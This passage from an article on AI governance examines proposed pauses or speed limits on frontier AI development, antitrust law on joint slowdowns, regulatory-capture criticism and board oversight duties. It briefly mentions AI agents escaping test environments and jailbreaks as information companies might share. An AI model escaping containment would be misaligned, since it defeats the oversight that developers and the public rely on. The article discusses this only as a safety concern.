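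The speed limit might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The faster AI was improving itself, the more this rule would slow it. If each generation took four months to build, a three-month wait would stretch the cycle to seven months and reduce the pace by 43%. If AI had shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would stretch it to four and reduce the pace by 75%. These figures assume that the company doesn't work on the next generation during the wait, which evaluators would have to check.

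Amodei regards the five principles as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override what the states have done, Mowshowitz reports.

#### OpenAI's position and the planned standards body

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI had also offered log-perplexity as a common measure of progress and agreed to some form of embedded evaluators. OpenAI's statement that AGI "must be democratically governed" implies that governments should have the final word on any such limit. An elected government has a better claim to decide this than two executives, but a company that leaves the decision to governments can keep developing more capable AI until they decide.

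Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August to work on broader questions about AGI and its governance. He and his team have been planning a public-private body to set and oversee safety standards, according to The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that by mid-September the company had been working on safety with Google and Anthropic for several weeks.

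A body built around those three companies would include the three developers that used the most compute in December 2025. It would still need Meta and SpaceX, which could otherwise ignore its standards. Even then, the standards would slow development only if companies had to meet them before continuing and if meeting them took time.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law could block an agreement before the companies settle any of these details. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court would first ask whether there was an agreement. A company that decides on its own to pause hasn't made one. A public promise to pause if rivals do is less clear, because it can look like an offer that rivals accept by pausing.

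The September statements had led to a lawsuit by the 21st, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. It claimed that the companies had coordinated to slow AI development and might have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Four executives praising the same idea in public is weak evidence of an agreement, much weaker than a signed pact would be.

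If there is an agreement between competitors, the court in most cases weighs its benefits to competition against its harm, a test called the rule of reason. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that the court condemns them without considering any justification. These normally include agreements to restrict output, such as two mills agreeing to produce less steel. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to develop and release fewer products.

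Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, so its members should be allowed to refuse to compete on price. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

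How companies arrange a pause affects the risk. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
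| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| The companies promise each other to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| A statute requires them to pause | Mostly gone, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

A firm commitment, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold. They also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement and what its terms were.

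#### Existing safe harbours

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects some antitrust protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and damages can be limited to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. Holland & Knight warns that this protection is only partial for pacing agreements. The firm says a court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company choosing its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

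In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. A similar statement could cover details of a jailbreak or of how agents escaped from a test environment. It wouldn't necessarily cover the speed of development or the timing of releases, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Even if the department says it wouldn't, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

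Officials from both parties have doubted that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow companies to coordinate on safety and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the post under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Lehane also didn't think the three companies needed a waiver to talk about safety.

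These statements are mostly about cooperation to make products safe. A joint slowdown requires a different kind of agreement, to build less capable products or to build them later. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether such an agreement was ordinary cooperation on safety or needed special protection, so specialists had not yet settled the question.

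#### What government backing would change

Amodei suggested that the government could mediate between companies or waive some antitrust restrictions. New guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC could also help if they explained when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a pause. But only Congress could remove most of the danger, by requiring developers to stop when a model crossed a defined threshold.

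That gives Amodei's November principles an advantage over his September plan. Companies that obey the same speed limit don't have to promise each other anything. Congress could also bind a company that would never have signed an agreement. When Felstead wrote in June, nothing suggested that such a law was imminent, and in November the Trump administration's dislike of robust regulation made one no more likely.

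### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Critics accuse the leading companies of regulatory capture, meaning they would shape the rules to serve themselves. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulations would make it harder for new competitors to enter, while the exemption would let the existing ones cooperate. Axios reported that David Sacks also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

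Accounts differ on how broad an exemption the companies sought. Amodei described a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes its own structure for safety talks.

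Amodei gives the critics some support in his September essay, where he promises developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every leading company slows by the same amount, each keeps its position without having to outspend the others. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller competitor, objected to "commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. The Tribune makes a similar complaint about Hassabis's planned body, which it expects to give AI companies too much influence over its funding and operation. It also asks who would choose the embedded evaluators.

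The companies can reasonably reply that a speed limit at the frontier would be a poor way to keep out competitors, because it restricts only those already there and gives everyone behind them time to catch up. Amodei also says that Anthropic has supported regulation for years despite accusations of regulatory capture. That history shows consistency but doesn't rule out self-interest.

Who benefits would depend on the details of the law. Compulsory tests cost a small developer a larger share of its budget than they cost Google, so rules that applied well below the frontier would protect the leaders. A speed limit that applied only to the most capable models would mostly restrict the companies asking for it. The companies would have less influence if a regulator chose and paid the evaluators than if a body they ran themselves did so. The critics' case is strongest against an exemption for private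 agreements, because the companies would choose both the limits and who checks them. Felstead favours some legal protection for a pause but wants it to be narrow for the same reason.

### What each board would still have to do

An agreement or a law would still depend on decisions inside each company. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives boards a specific role. President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary accord in late September. It has four layers, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*:

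- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

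The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. But the accord doesn't create a common auditor or require a particular method of testing, so two companies could both comply while checking very different things. It covers how companies control their models but doesn't limit how fast they improve them.

For a joint slowdown, a board would have to do more. It would need to turn a general promise into instructions about particular training runs, experiments and teams, because managers could otherwise move forbidden work into a project with a different name. It would have to give evaluators access to unreleased models and records of the company's compute use, and let them report violations without asking management first. It would also have to decide in advance what evidence about rivals would justify resuming. If it waited until it heard a rumour about a competitor, it would be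 deciding under pressure, with managers who might want to restart.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's directors could at least order their managers to comply with an agreement, if they were willing to face opposition from staff and investors. At SpaceX, an independent committee could report that the company was breaking the agreement, but Musk, with 85% of the votes, could replace the committee's members. SpaceX's compliance would therefore depend on Musk's willingness to keep his promise, and the other companies would have to decide whether that was enough before they slowed down.
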